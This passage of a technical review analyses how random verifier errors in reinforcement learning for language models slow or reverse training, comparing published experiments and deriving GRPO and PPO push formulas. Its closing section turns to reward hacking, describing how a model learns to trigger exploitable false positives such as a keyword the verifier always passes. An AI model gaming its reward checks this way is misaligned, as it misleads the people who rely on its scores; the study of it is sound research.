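The penalty limits the damage from a misleading verifier. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, where J is −0.1, the same calculation gives a final pass rate of 16%, compared with 0 without the penalty. The model still ends up worse than it started, although Rad and colleagues call this a rescue on their project page.

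### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They used groups of 8 and no KL penalty, and drew the reward error independently for each response. Each run lasted two epochs, or 1,410 steps. They averaged five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate a | False negative rate b | pass@1 | Change from untrained model |
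|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 points |

Accuracy moved in the predicted directions, rising when J was positive, barely changing at J = 0, and collapsing at J = −0.1. It also improved in two further settings at J = 0.3, by different amounts depending on which kind of error dominated.

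The predicted speed at J = 0.7 is also roughly right. If every problem had a pass rate of 13%, the push formula for groups of 8 would give about 61% of the clean speed, and the noisy runs achieved 73% of the clean gain. Closer agreement would be partly luck, because pass rates vary between problems and a noisy run can catch up once the clean run begins to slow down.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the bandit model predicts. Because |J| is so small, the predicted decline is less than a tenth as fast as the clean run's improvement, but the language model lost 12.6 points in the time the clean run took to gain 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer responses, which reach the length limit and automatically get reward 0, and that these false negatives lower J further. Shared weights may also contribute, because a model that learns to write broken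 code fails on all problems at once, while the bandit model assumes that performance on each prompt declines separately. The experiment confirms that performance falls when J is negative, but not the speed the equation predicts.

It also provides no direct evidence about whether noise changes where training ends. Accuracy was still rising in all the runs with positive J when they stopped. They ended at different accuracies, which would happen whether noise only slowed training or also lowered the ceiling. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are agnostic about the long-run behavior. In the bandit model, training ends at a pass rate of 100% on every training prompt, and the clean run was still far from that, at 20.8% on validation problems.

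### Buying accuracy with more responses

If noise only slows training, enough extra compute should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO, and added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates. They varied compute by sampling 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt.

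The accuracy gap between clean and noisy rewards persisted as the number of responses grew, and each increase in compute helped much less than the one before. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute and verifier quality are not interchangeable, and that reducing false negatives helps more than adding compute.

This contradicts part of Rad and colleagues' claim that either more responses or more training steps should speed up progress toward the same endpoint. Their equation includes the number of steps but not the number of responses per prompt, because it describes the average update. In the bandit model, using more responses per prompt makes a run follow the predicted path more closely but doesn't move it along that path much faster. After the same number of updates, a noisy run with 32 responses per prompt should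 therefore still trail a clean one. Each of Mitsuhashi and colleagues' runs made a single pass over the training data, so the noisy runs had no extra time to catch up.

Diminishing returns from extra responses aren't by themselves evidence of noise either. *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how to divide sampling compute in reinforcement learning for language models, treats responses per problem, problems per batch and update steps as three separate resources. It finds that the best number of responses per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off. So part of the flattening that Mitsuhashi and colleagues observed could have occurred even with a perfect verifier.

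Their training also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and with any such penalty the bandit model predicts a lower endpoint for noisy rewards. It's unclear whether a penalty that small had time to matter within one epoch. Each setting had only one seed, so small differences between neighboring settings could be chance. In an appendix, Mitsuhashi and colleagues extended the range to 64 responses, and the extra compute offset the noise in many cases. They also note that noisy runs need more steps. Both observations fit the view that noise slows training without changing where it ends better than they fit the abstract's conclusion.

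### What would reconcile the two

On this reading, the studies measured different things. Rad and colleagues' equation is about the number of updates, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues made one pass over the training data and varied how precisely each update was estimated. Both sets of results would follow if noise slows training and neither study trained long enough to reach the end point.

Noise could also lower final accuracy in a way that the bandit model leaves out. With clean rewards, a prompt that the model always solves no longer changes the weights, but with false negatives it keeps changing them. At b = 0.25, about 90% of groups of 8 for such a prompt still contain a mix of rewards and cause an update. These updates have no consistent direction, and in the bandit their effect vanishes as g nears 1. In a network with shared weights, though, each update can also disturb the answers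 to other prompts. At a constant learning rate, these disturbances could hold accuracy below the level reached with clean rewards indefinitely.

More responses per prompt would reduce the scatter in the updates, but four times as many would only halve it, which would produce the diminishing returns that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found. Lowering the learning rate late in training would also reduce the scatter. If lowering the rate closed the gap, the cause would be scatter rather than a weaker signal.

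To separate these explanations, an experimenter would train clean and noisy runs without a KL penalty until both stopped improving, then lower the learning rate and continue. They would measure accuracy both on the training prompts, which the bandit model describes, and on held-out questions. Clean training should reach a high plateau on the chosen task. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of systematic verifier errors, uses arithmetic problems tuned so that a clean run's average reward rises from about 0.2 to 0.9 over 500 training steps. The same problems would suit this test, with independent random flips in place of the systematic errors.

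It would also need several seeds, because even clean runs don't settle at a single value. In Hou's two clean 200-step runs on GSM8K, one seed peaked at 55.3% at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points, while the other peaked at 53.6% at the last step. With one seed per setting, a noisy run that levels off two or three points lower could just reflect this variation.

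## How much random flipping training tolerates

The bandit model predicts that random flips at any rate below 50% slow learning without reversing it. Controlled sweeps measure how much accuracy a run of ordinary length loses as the flip rate rises. Plesner and colleagues repeated their main sweep more often than the other studies, with 37 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each.

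### Whole-group flips on Python problems

The model trained on 374 problems and was evaluated on 90 others with uncorrupted tests. Its average reward on those 90 was 0.487 before training. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 48 problems. In the main sweep, each time a problem came up, a new random draw determined whether to reverse the test results for all 16 responses. To avoid picking a lucky checkpoint, Plesner and colleagues averaged each run's scores at steps 239 and 259, the last two evaluations that all the runs shared.

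| Flip rate | 1 − 2p | Runs | Average reward | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
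| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 20% of rewards flipped, the noisy runs finished within one point of the clean runs. At 30%, they gained 95% as much as the clean runs. The gap then grew quickly, reaching 8.4 points at 40%, and at 50% the average model scored lower than before training.

The intervals allow for larger losses than these averages, such as almost three points at 20%. The intervals also cover only the variation between training seeds on the same 90 problems, and a single problem is worth more than one point. Plesner and colleagues therefore do not claim a one-point tolerance. Comparing each run's best score instead gives p-values of 0.028 at 25% and 0.023 at 30%. These are not adjusted for the eight comparisons with the same clean runs, and a Bonferroni correction would leave only the drops at 40% and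 50% significant.

Repetition probably explains part of the sharp bend between 30% and 40%. Over 260 steps, the trainer visits each problem about 33 times. The chance that more than half of those visits carry reversed rewards is under 1% at a flip rate of 30%, but about 12% at 40%. This calculation treats every visit as equally important and ignores what the model learns from other problems. It also assumes that flips are redrawn at each visit, because repetition would reinforce errors that stayed the same.

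### Why a whole-group flip reverses the advantages

A whole-group flip turns every reward r into 1 − r, so the group mean m becomes 1 − m. Each response's distance from the mean changes sign:

(1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m) = −(rᵢ − m)

The standard deviation stays the same, because the distances keep their sizes. Every advantage Aᵢ therefore becomes −Aᵢ, whether the rewards are ones and zeros or fractions of tests passed. At flip rate p, the average advantage is

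(1 − p) × Aᵢ + p × (−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p) × Aᵢ

If 30% of groups have all their rewards flipped, those groups push the model in the opposite direction while the other 70% push it in the right one, leaving 40% of the clean push on average at any pass rate. Under GRPO, flipping single responses at the same rate weakens the push more than flipping whole groups when the pass rate is far from 50%. With large groups, a 90% pass rate and 10% flips, GRPO keeps 80% of the clean push if whole groups are flipped and 62% if single responses are.

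Whole-group flips also add less harmful noise, because they can only move the model forward or backward along the group's clean update. Flipping single responses adds errors in other directions, for example by ranking one correct response above another that is just as good.

Whole-group flips and per-response flips differ most on problems the model has already solved. If all 16 responses are correct, a whole-group flip gives them all a reward of 0, so every advantage stays at zero. If each response instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, about 81% of these groups end up with mixed rewards and produce an update. When exactly one response is rejected, it gets an advantage of −3.75 and the other 15 get +0.25 each (with G − 1 in the standard deviation, as in Plesner and colleagues' code). All-correct groups become common as training succeeds. In the clean runs, pass@1 peaked at 0.814 and pass@16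 at 0.894, so about nine in ten responses were correct on the problems the model could solve.

The reversal is exact only if every response in the group contains a code block. The penalty for a missing block never flips, so a response without code stays at the bottom of its group even when the other rewards flip.

### Single responses and single tests

Plesner and colleagues compared their four noise structures at a flip rate of 10%. They also trained GLM4 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from a different family. Its average reward before training was 0.609. Each cell gives the best reward during training, followed by the final reward.

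| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900, 0.884 | 0.905, 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.891, 0.883 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| One test, for every response | 0.893, 0.881 | 0.891, 0.869 |
| All tests of one response | 0.864, 0.863 | 0.866, 0.835 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854, 0.852 | 0.875, 0.864 |

For both models, errors shared by the whole group lowered the best reward by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors that hit responses separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. The evidence is thin because, outside the clean and whole-group rows, each Qwen result averages two seeds and each GLM result comes from one. Which of the two separate designs was worse also differed between the models.

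The way rewards are calculated explains why flipping one test for every program in a group causes only a small loss. Suppose one program passes all three tests and another passes none. Flipping one test changes their rewards from 1 and 0 to 2/3 and 1/3, so the better program still gets the higher reward. Their order reverses only if at least two of the three tests flip, which happens in 2.8% of groups at a flip rate of 10%.

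Flipping one test result changes a response's reward by only a third, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the smaller size of the error. In a group of 16 correct programs, one false test failure lowers a program's reward from 1 to 2/3, but the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so the program's normalized reward is still −3.75. Flipping individual tests also affects more programs. At a 10% flip rate, 27% of fully correct programs lose at least one test, and fewer than 1% of groups of 16 correct programs keep identical rewards.

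### Whole-question flips under PPO

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, ran a similar sweep on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems using PPO without a KL penalty. They sampled four responses per question and flipped the rewards of all four together, at rates from 0% to 50%.

On MATH-500, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped. At 50%, training collapsed. The curves fluctuated more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the run with 20% flips peaked above the clean one. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the two benchmarks. They don't report how much results varied between seeds, so the 3.8-point gap on MATH-500 has no margin of error.

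This design resembles whole-group flipping, but PPO's baseline comes from a separate model, the critic, which learns from the same noisy rewards. At a pass rate of 5% and a flip rate of 40%, a critic that has learned the average observed reward predicts 0.41. A wrong response then gets an advantage of −0.41 if its question is not flipped and +0.59 if it is. At that pass rate, 81% of questions have no correct response among the four. GRPO would make no update on those questions, flipped or not, but PPO raises the probability of all four wrong answers whenever a flip occurs. On average, a correct response still gets 0.2 more than a wrong one, again 1 − 2p, but the updates vary more.

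The model in this experiment also had little chance to see a question again and average out an error. Training updated its weights about 130 times, on at most 128 questions each time, or fewer than 17,000 in total. A run that doesn't repeat questions would therefore cover less than a third of the data. If the model sees each question only once, resampled and persistent errors have the same effect.

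Lv and colleagues did not test flipping single responses, but they claim it would only make rewards sparser and slow training, with little effect on final accuracy. They account for correct responses that miss their reward but not for wrong responses that gain one. Plesner and colleagues' results at 10% also count against their claim for GRPO. For PPO, though, Lv and colleagues could be right that single-response flips are milder, because four independent errors on a question partly cancel, unlike four identical ones. Testing this would require running both kinds of flip under both algorithms.

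Lv and colleagues instead hypothesize that training tolerates flipped rewards because responses with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. But the factor 1 − 2p is enough to explain learning with 40% of rewards flipped. The collapse at 50% also shows that rewarding right and wrong responses equally often does not help, however good the reasoning in the wrong ones.

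Their second experiment gives better evidence about what the model already knew. They rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer, and accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% before it declined. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about correctness. The run with 40% flips kept 95% of the clean gain measured from the untrained model, but only 1.8 of the 5.6 points that clean rewards added over the phrase-reward run. A model can therefore look very tolerant of errors because correct rewards had little to add.

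### Models of different strength

| Model | Training | Flip rate | Compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (Plesner and colleagues) | GRPO, whole groups | 30% | 2.0 points lower late in training |
| GLM4 9B (Plesner and colleagues) | GRPO, whole groups | 10% | 0.5 points lower at best, 1.1 higher at the end |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Plesner and colleagues) | GRPO, whole groups | 10% | 0.7 points lower at best, 3.7 higher at the end |
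| Qwen2.5-7B (Lv and colleagues) | PPO, whole questions | 40% | 3.8 points lower at best |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Lv and colleagues) | PPO, whole questions | 40% | Similar final accuracy, slower progress |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Lv and colleagues) | PPO, whole questions | 30% | Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 |
| OLMo-2 1B (Hou) | GRPO, single responses | 30% | Two seeds kept 61% and 83% of the gain |

Llama's collapse at a flip rate of 30% is the clearest exception to the rule that positive J means learning. Gupta and Joshi point out that J is 0.4 at that rate, which predicts slower progress, not collapse. A low starting pass rate does not explain the collapse by itself, because Qwen2.5-7B also started near 5% and tolerated a flip rate of 40%.

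How fast the pass rate rises probably matters more. When 40% of rewards are flipped, only 7% of rewarded responses are correct at a pass rate of 5%, but 60% are correct at a pass rate of 50%. A model whose pass rate rises quickly therefore spends few updates on mostly false rewards. Lv and colleagues found that Llama learned much less than the Qwen models even from clean rewards, which they attribute to weaker reasoning ability from pretraining. Llama would therefore have spent longer at low pass rates, where the rewards are least reliable.

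Llama's training was also unstable without noise. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, its reward peaked early at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. With noise, its best rewards ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 and did not fall steadily as the flip rate rose, though each noisy setting had only one run. These results give no sign that Llama is especially sensitive to flips under GRPO, but they come from a different task and algorithm than the collapse Lv and colleagues reported. A weaker learning signal also does not easily explain an accuracy of 0 on MATH-500, which looks more like a breakdown in the model's output that noise may only have triggered.

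There is no clear evidence that larger models tolerate more noise. In Plesner and colleagues' first comparison at 40% flips, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.804 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.769. After they added more runs of the larger model, its average rose to 0.817, above the smaller model's score. Lv and colleagues expect their findings to hold for Qwen models with 14 and 70 billion parameters, because those models reason better, but they did not train any. The largest model in these sweeps has 9 billion parameters.

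Evidence outside the Qwen family is also limited. Hou's OLMo-2 runs were short, and those with 30% flips have no test-set scores. Gupta and Joshi report that an OLMo model in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* ended below its clean run when the verifier rejected half of the correct responses.

### What moves the apparent threshold

Even for one model and one kind of flip, the tolerated rate depends on how researchers measure it and how they train. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 50% flips, the best reward averaged 0.599, which is 11 points above the untrained model. The reward late in training averaged 0.355, which is 13 points below the untrained model, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between seeds. The best scores suggest moderate learning, while the late scores show that some runs collapsed. The choice of measure also matters at 30% flips, where the interval for the loss in reward excludes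 zero for best scores (−3.7 to −0.4 points) but not for late scores.

Best scores can also hide instability unrelated to noise. In one of Hou's clean runs, with three times the usual learning rate, accuracy reached 47.8% at step 30 and fell to 37.2% by step 80.

The choice of metric can also hide a loss. At a flip rate of 40%, pass@1 in Plesner and colleagues' runs peaked at 0.756, compared with 0.814 for clean training, while pass@16 was 0.894 in both cases. The models trained with flipped rewards solved as many problems given 16 attempts, but less reliably. Each figure averages only two runs, and pass@1 was higher with 10% flips than with clean training, so small differences mean little.

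Even a high flip rate can look harmless on a task where clean training improves accuracy only a little. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on 198 others, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The best accuracy was 54.0% before training, 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% flips and 60.3% with 30% flips. Losing a third of the six-point gain from clean training would lower accuracy by two points, or about four questions. With one run per setting, the experiment cannot reliably detect a loss of that size.

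Ordinary training settings can matter as much as a high flip rate. Plesner and colleagues usually sampled training responses at a temperature of 1.0. When they lowered it to 0.7, which makes the model favor its most likely words, one run of Qwen3 8B without flips had a best reward of 0.803, below the 0.817 average with 40% flips at the usual temperature. Changing the batch size lowered the score by 5.5 points, also in a single run without flips. A flip rate that is tolerable in one setup may therefore not be in another, and a sweep that changes both the noise and the setup cannot separate their effects.

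The MBPP experiments also left part of the reward uncorrupted. Early responses often ran out of tokens before they produced any code, and a fixed penalty discouraged this at every flip rate. Plesner and colleagues cannot say how much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer and how much from better programming. If the model mostly learned to finish, the sweep overstates how well training on correctness works despite the flips.

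When noise mainly slows learning, the threshold depends on how long training runs. In Lv and colleagues' sweep, accuracy leveled off within 150 steps, and on MBPP the model saw each problem dozens of times, so the noisy runs had time to catch up. The MBPP runs at J = 0.4 kept 95% of the clean gain. Rad and colleagues' coding runs ended while accuracy was still rising, and kept only 73% at J = 0.7. The two experiments also differ in the kind of flip, the model and the data, but stopping early by itself makes a given flip rate look more harmful.

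When the trainer takes several updates on the same responses, clipping changes the effect of a flip. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and its probability has risen to 1.5 times the old value, beyond the cap of 1.2. With clean rewards, the token gets no further push. If the group flips, the advantage is −1 and the objective pushes the probability back down. At a flip rate of 30%, the average push is 0.3 back toward the old model, and it grows with the flip rate. The factor 1 − 2p is exact inside the clipping range but leaves out this effect beyond it.

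Hou took 32 updates on each batch of clean responses and found that runs without clipping finished 3.5 to 6.3 points below the reference run, while clipped runs matched it. Some of the accuracy lost in a noise study without clipping could therefore come from the lack of clipping. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping and with a KL penalty, and random flips lowered accuracy in their runs by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Neither Plesner and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues used a KL penalty, so their sweeps don't measure the drop in final accuracy that noise causes when training includes one.

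Training also tolerates more verifier errors than choosing among sampled answers does. Hou sampled 32 answers to each of 512 questions from the untrained OLMo-2 model and used the same verifier to choose one answer per question. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of its verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, leaving 57% of that gain, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, leaving 14%. In training, the same 10% error rate reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Choosing an answer relies on a single set of verdicts, so one false pass can decide the result, whereas training adds up thousands of verdicts, so random errors partly cancel.

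## Why random false positives and random false negatives do different damage

The sweeps above flipped rewards for correct and wrong responses at the same rate, but real verifiers usually make one kind of error more often than the other. J subtracts both error rates from 1, so it depends only on their sum. Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers that both had a J of 0.3. The strict one rejected 70% of correct responses and never accepted a wrong one, while the lenient one accepted 70% of wrong responses and never rejected a correct one. In their coding experiment, training raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt from 12.8% to 16.0% with the strict verifier and to 14.6% with the lenient one. These improvements were 40% and 23% of the gain from clean rewards.

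The 1.4-point difference is about eight of the 594 validation problems. The results table doesn't include the spread across the five runs behind each figure, so the difference could be partly chance, but its direction is the one the push formula predicts at this pass rate.

### The order depends on the pass rate

The push toward correct responses depends on the observed reward rate q as well as on J. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the strict verifier rewards 3.8% of all responses and the lenient one rewards 73.8%, so the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 with the strict verifier and 0.44 with the lenient one. GRPO divides by this standard deviation. In very large groups, the push is therefore J, which is 0.3 for both verifiers, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 1.56 with the strict verifier and 0.68 with the lenient one.

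Rad and colleagues used groups of 8, where the difference between the strict and lenient verifiers is much smaller. Under the strict verifier, most groups contain no reward and contribute nothing, which lowers the push to 0.75. The push is 0.60 under the lenient verifier and 2.26 with clean rewards. On this calculation, the strict run should keep 33% of the clean speed and the lenient run 27%.

| Pass rate | Strict, groups of 8 | Lenient, groups of 8 | Strict, very large groups | Lenient, very large groups |
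|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.47 | 0.66 |
| 12.8% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 87.2% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.56 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 2.47 |

*Push toward correct responses at J = 0.3, calculated from the formula and not measured in training.*

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because swapping a and b has the same effect on the push as replacing the pass rate g with 1 − g. The swap turns q into 1 minus the value q would have at pass rate 1 − g, and the standard deviation is the same for q and 1 − q. Random false positives therefore slow learning more than random false negatives on prompts with a pass rate below 50%, and less on prompts with a pass rate above 50%.

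An earlier result may show the other half of this pattern. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did on grade-school math. This is the predicted order if their models solved more than half of the problems for most of the run.

The formula explains the direction of Rad and colleagues' gap better than its size. They measured a bigger gap than the groups-of-8 calculation gives, even though that calculation probably overstates the effect. Pass rates vary between problems, and progress is fastest on problems with pass rates near 50%, where the two errors do equal damage.

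Noisier updates may account for the rest. By the signal-to-scatter calculation used earlier for symmetric flips, the strict verifier would need about 3.7 times as many responses as a perfect one to give equally reliable updates at this pass rate, and the lenient verifier would need about 19 times as many. This difference doesn't depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, both verifiers give the same average push, 0.26 in groups of 8, but the lenient one still adds far more scatter.

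Rad and colleagues instead take the gap as support for their result that, late in training, wrong responses disappear more slowly if the verifier rejects some correct ones. But that result implies the lenient verifier should have done better, and it did worse. The result also describes pass rates close to 100%, whereas these runs ended at 16.0% and 14.6%.

The bandit model can fit both findings. With one correct and one wrong type of response, the mirror symmetry implies that both runs take the same number of steps to get from 12.8% to 87.2%. The strict run is ahead throughout, and the lenient run overtakes it afterwards. Two epochs of training covered only the beginning of this process.

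### Withheld credit and false credit

The two errors also affect a group differently. A false negative occurs when the strict verifier rejects a correct response. At a pass rate of 12.8%, there is a 76% chance that it rejects the other seven responses as well. The group then produces no update, so the model misses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything false. In the other 24% of cases, at least one other response passes, and the rejected correct response usually gets an advantage of −0.38, the same mild penalty as the wrong responses in the group.

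A false positive from the lenient verifier reinforces a wrong response unless all eight responses in the group pass, which happens for 12% of false positives. In a typical group, six responses pass and two fail. Each passing response gets an advantage of +0.58, although on average only one of the six is correct. The lenient verifier produces an update in 91% of groups, and about a third of those groups contain no correct response. The strict verifier produces an update in only 27% of groups, but every response it rewards is correct.

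The lenient run could still learn because random false credit mostly cancels over many groups, and every response marked as failing was wrong. In the typical group, each failing response gets −1.73.

The comparison reverses at a pass rate of 87.2%, where the strict verifier penalizes 88% of the correct responses it rejects, while the lenient one reinforces only 24% of the wrong responses it accepts.

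### A sweep that could not separate the two errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with 25 combinations of false negative and false positive rates, each between 5% and 50%. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the best reward was 0.896. With the rates swapped, it was 0.878. Among the ten pairs of runs with swapped rates, the run with more false negatives scored higher in six, the run with more false positives scored higher in three, and one pair tied.

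In the revised version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues explain that their design can't show that false positives are worse, though this result looks like mild evidence that they are. For each group they made two random draws. The first decided whether every passed test in the group became a failure, and the second whether every failed test became a pass. With rates of 50% and 5%, neither draw takes effect in 47.5% of groups, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Both take effect in 2.5% of groups and reverse the advantages. In the remaining 50% only one takes effect, so all the rewards are equal and the group produces no update.

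Swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change these percentages, so the model receives the same distribution of updates from a verifier that mostly rejects correct programs as from one that mostly accepts wrong programs. The fixed penalty for responses without a code block doesn't change this, because those responses rank last whichever draw takes effect. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, each response had its own draw, so a false positive could raise one wrong response above another, and swapping the rates did change the updates.

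The mirrored runs are statistically equivalent, so the differences between them show how much results vary by chance. Their best rewards differ by 1.3 points on average and by as much as 2.6. These differences are about the size of the gap in Rad and colleagues' experiment, although that gap is between averages of five runs.

In the same sweep, with the false positive and false negative rates both at 50%, J is 0, yet the best reward was 0.781, which is 71% of the clean gain. Most of that gain probably came from the format penalty, which was not corrupted.

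### Both errors in real training data

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested each kind of error on competitive programming problems in *AceReason-Nemotron*. They gave a reward of 1 only if a program passed every test, and trained with GRPO without a KL penalty.

One training run simulated false negatives by adding problems whose tests could not be verified or whose official solution failed its own tests. Its accuracy on the evaluation set leveled off below that of the clean run. Another run simulated false positives by adding unfiltered problems from other training sets, some with tests too weak to catch wrong programs. Its test accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training.

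Chen and colleagues suggest that false negatives make the model abandon correct algorithms. GRPO can only push the model away from a correct program if another program in the same group passes. When a test suite rejects even the official solution, usually every program fails and the problem produces no update. Wasted samples could therefore explain part of the plateau. Chen and colleagues suspect that the drop occurred because the model learned to skip corner cases or write brute-force programs that are too slow for stricter tests.

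The contrast between a plateau and a sudden drop is suggestive, but it doesn't show what random errors do at equal J. Chen and colleagues give no error rates for the added problems, so nobody can calculate J for either run. The same errors also recur each time the model trains on a problem, and the added problems may differ from the rest in other ways, such as difficulty. Rad and colleagues cite this work as a controlled experiment showing that an imbalance between the two kinds of error causes collapse, but it doesn't establish that.

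Weak tests don't always have this effect either. Gupta and Joshi list a study of leaky unit tests in which training reward rose by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy barely changed.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of error from their own training data. They dropped problems that accept several valid outputs, since comparing against one stored output would reject correct programs, and they chose tests that cover edge cases. They also dropped every problem that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 failed all eight times, which removes broken problems along with very hard ones. This left 8,520 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which builds on the same collection, also filters its problems and states that both errors degrade training, but it cites Chen and colleagues for this and does not retest it.

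### Precision or J

Verifier designers have to trade false positives against false negatives, and the literature gives conflicting advice on how to do it. Some work recommends high precision, even if the verifier then rejects many correct responses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches verifiers for faults before training, concentrates on false positives because they are "more directly connected to reward hacking" than false negatives. Rad and colleagues also call false positives especially dangerous, but their theory supports the opposing advice to maximize J, because J alone determines whether training still moves the model in the right direction when errors are random.

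The reward-hacking argument is about false positives that the model can learn to trigger, so it doesn't settle what to do about random ones. Another argument for precision comes from using a verifier to choose answers. If a system samples until a response passes, its accuracy equals the verifier's precision. At a pass rate of 12.8%, that is 100% with the strict verifier and 17% with the lenient one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites earlier work showing that extra sampling can't raise accuracy above this limit. Training has no such limit when errors are random, because wrong responses that fail also shape the update.

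Plesner and colleagues' experiment with judge models is only weak evidence that precision matters more than recall. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. However, each judge was used in only one run, and a judge's precision also depends on the model being trained, so the smaller judge's low precision may be partly a result of poor training rather than its cause.

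The direct evidence is better for reducing false negatives. TinyV uses a small model to recheck responses that a rule-based math verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 54.46 with the false negatives repaired and 51.82 without the repair. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not contradict this finding, since the tasks and verifier changes differ.

For random errors, the correlation between the observed and clean rewards is a better target than precision or J. This correlation also determines how many extra responses are needed with a noisy verifier. If one verifier has a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, and another has a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the first always has higher precision and the second always has higher J.

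| Pass rate | Correlation with first verifier (J = 0.48) | Correlation with second verifier (J = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 12.8% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.76 |

*Calculated for independent random errors.*

Choosing the verifier with the higher J gives the less reliable one for hard prompts, and choosing by precision gives the less reliable one for prompts of medium difficulty. On hard prompts, the first verifier gives steadier updates than the second, but not stronger ones. In groups of 8, the second verifier gives a larger average push at every pass rate, because its J is 1.56 times as high and the normalization can change the push by a factor of at most 1.43.

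A designer can also leave the verifier as it is and change how much training relies on each kind of verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers verifiers whose rejections are nearly always right but whose acceptances are often wrong. It treats rejected responses as trusted counterexamples and accepted ones as unlabeled.

How much a model can learn from such a verifier depends on how many wrong responses the verifier catches. In the paper, public code tests caught 82–91% of wrong programs, and constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35–56% of wrong answers. A language model that judged its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Even if it rejected no correct answers, its J would be at most 0.13. Relying only on its rejections would avoid rewarding wrong answers but leave roughly nine out of ten of them unpenalized.

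## Errors the model can learn to trigger

The calculations so far mostly assume that every wrong response has the same chance of passing. A verifier that passes any response containing the word "python" breaks this assumption, because its false positive rate grows as the model learns to write the word.

Suppose 5% of responses contain the word, and the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time with or without it. In a large group, the verifier passes all the responses with the word and a fifth of the rest, 24% in total. Each passing response gets an advantage of √(0.76/0.24), about +1.78. A response with the word always gets that advantage, while a response without it averages −0.09, so the updates make the word more common. Random false positives don't favor any feature in this way.

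As the word spreads, J falls toward 0 but never becomes negative, because this verifier never rejects a correct response. Experiments with planted triggers show that accuracy can still fall almost to zero, whereas the rule for random errors would predict that training slows and stalls without any loss of accuracy. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

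### Arithmetic with planted errors

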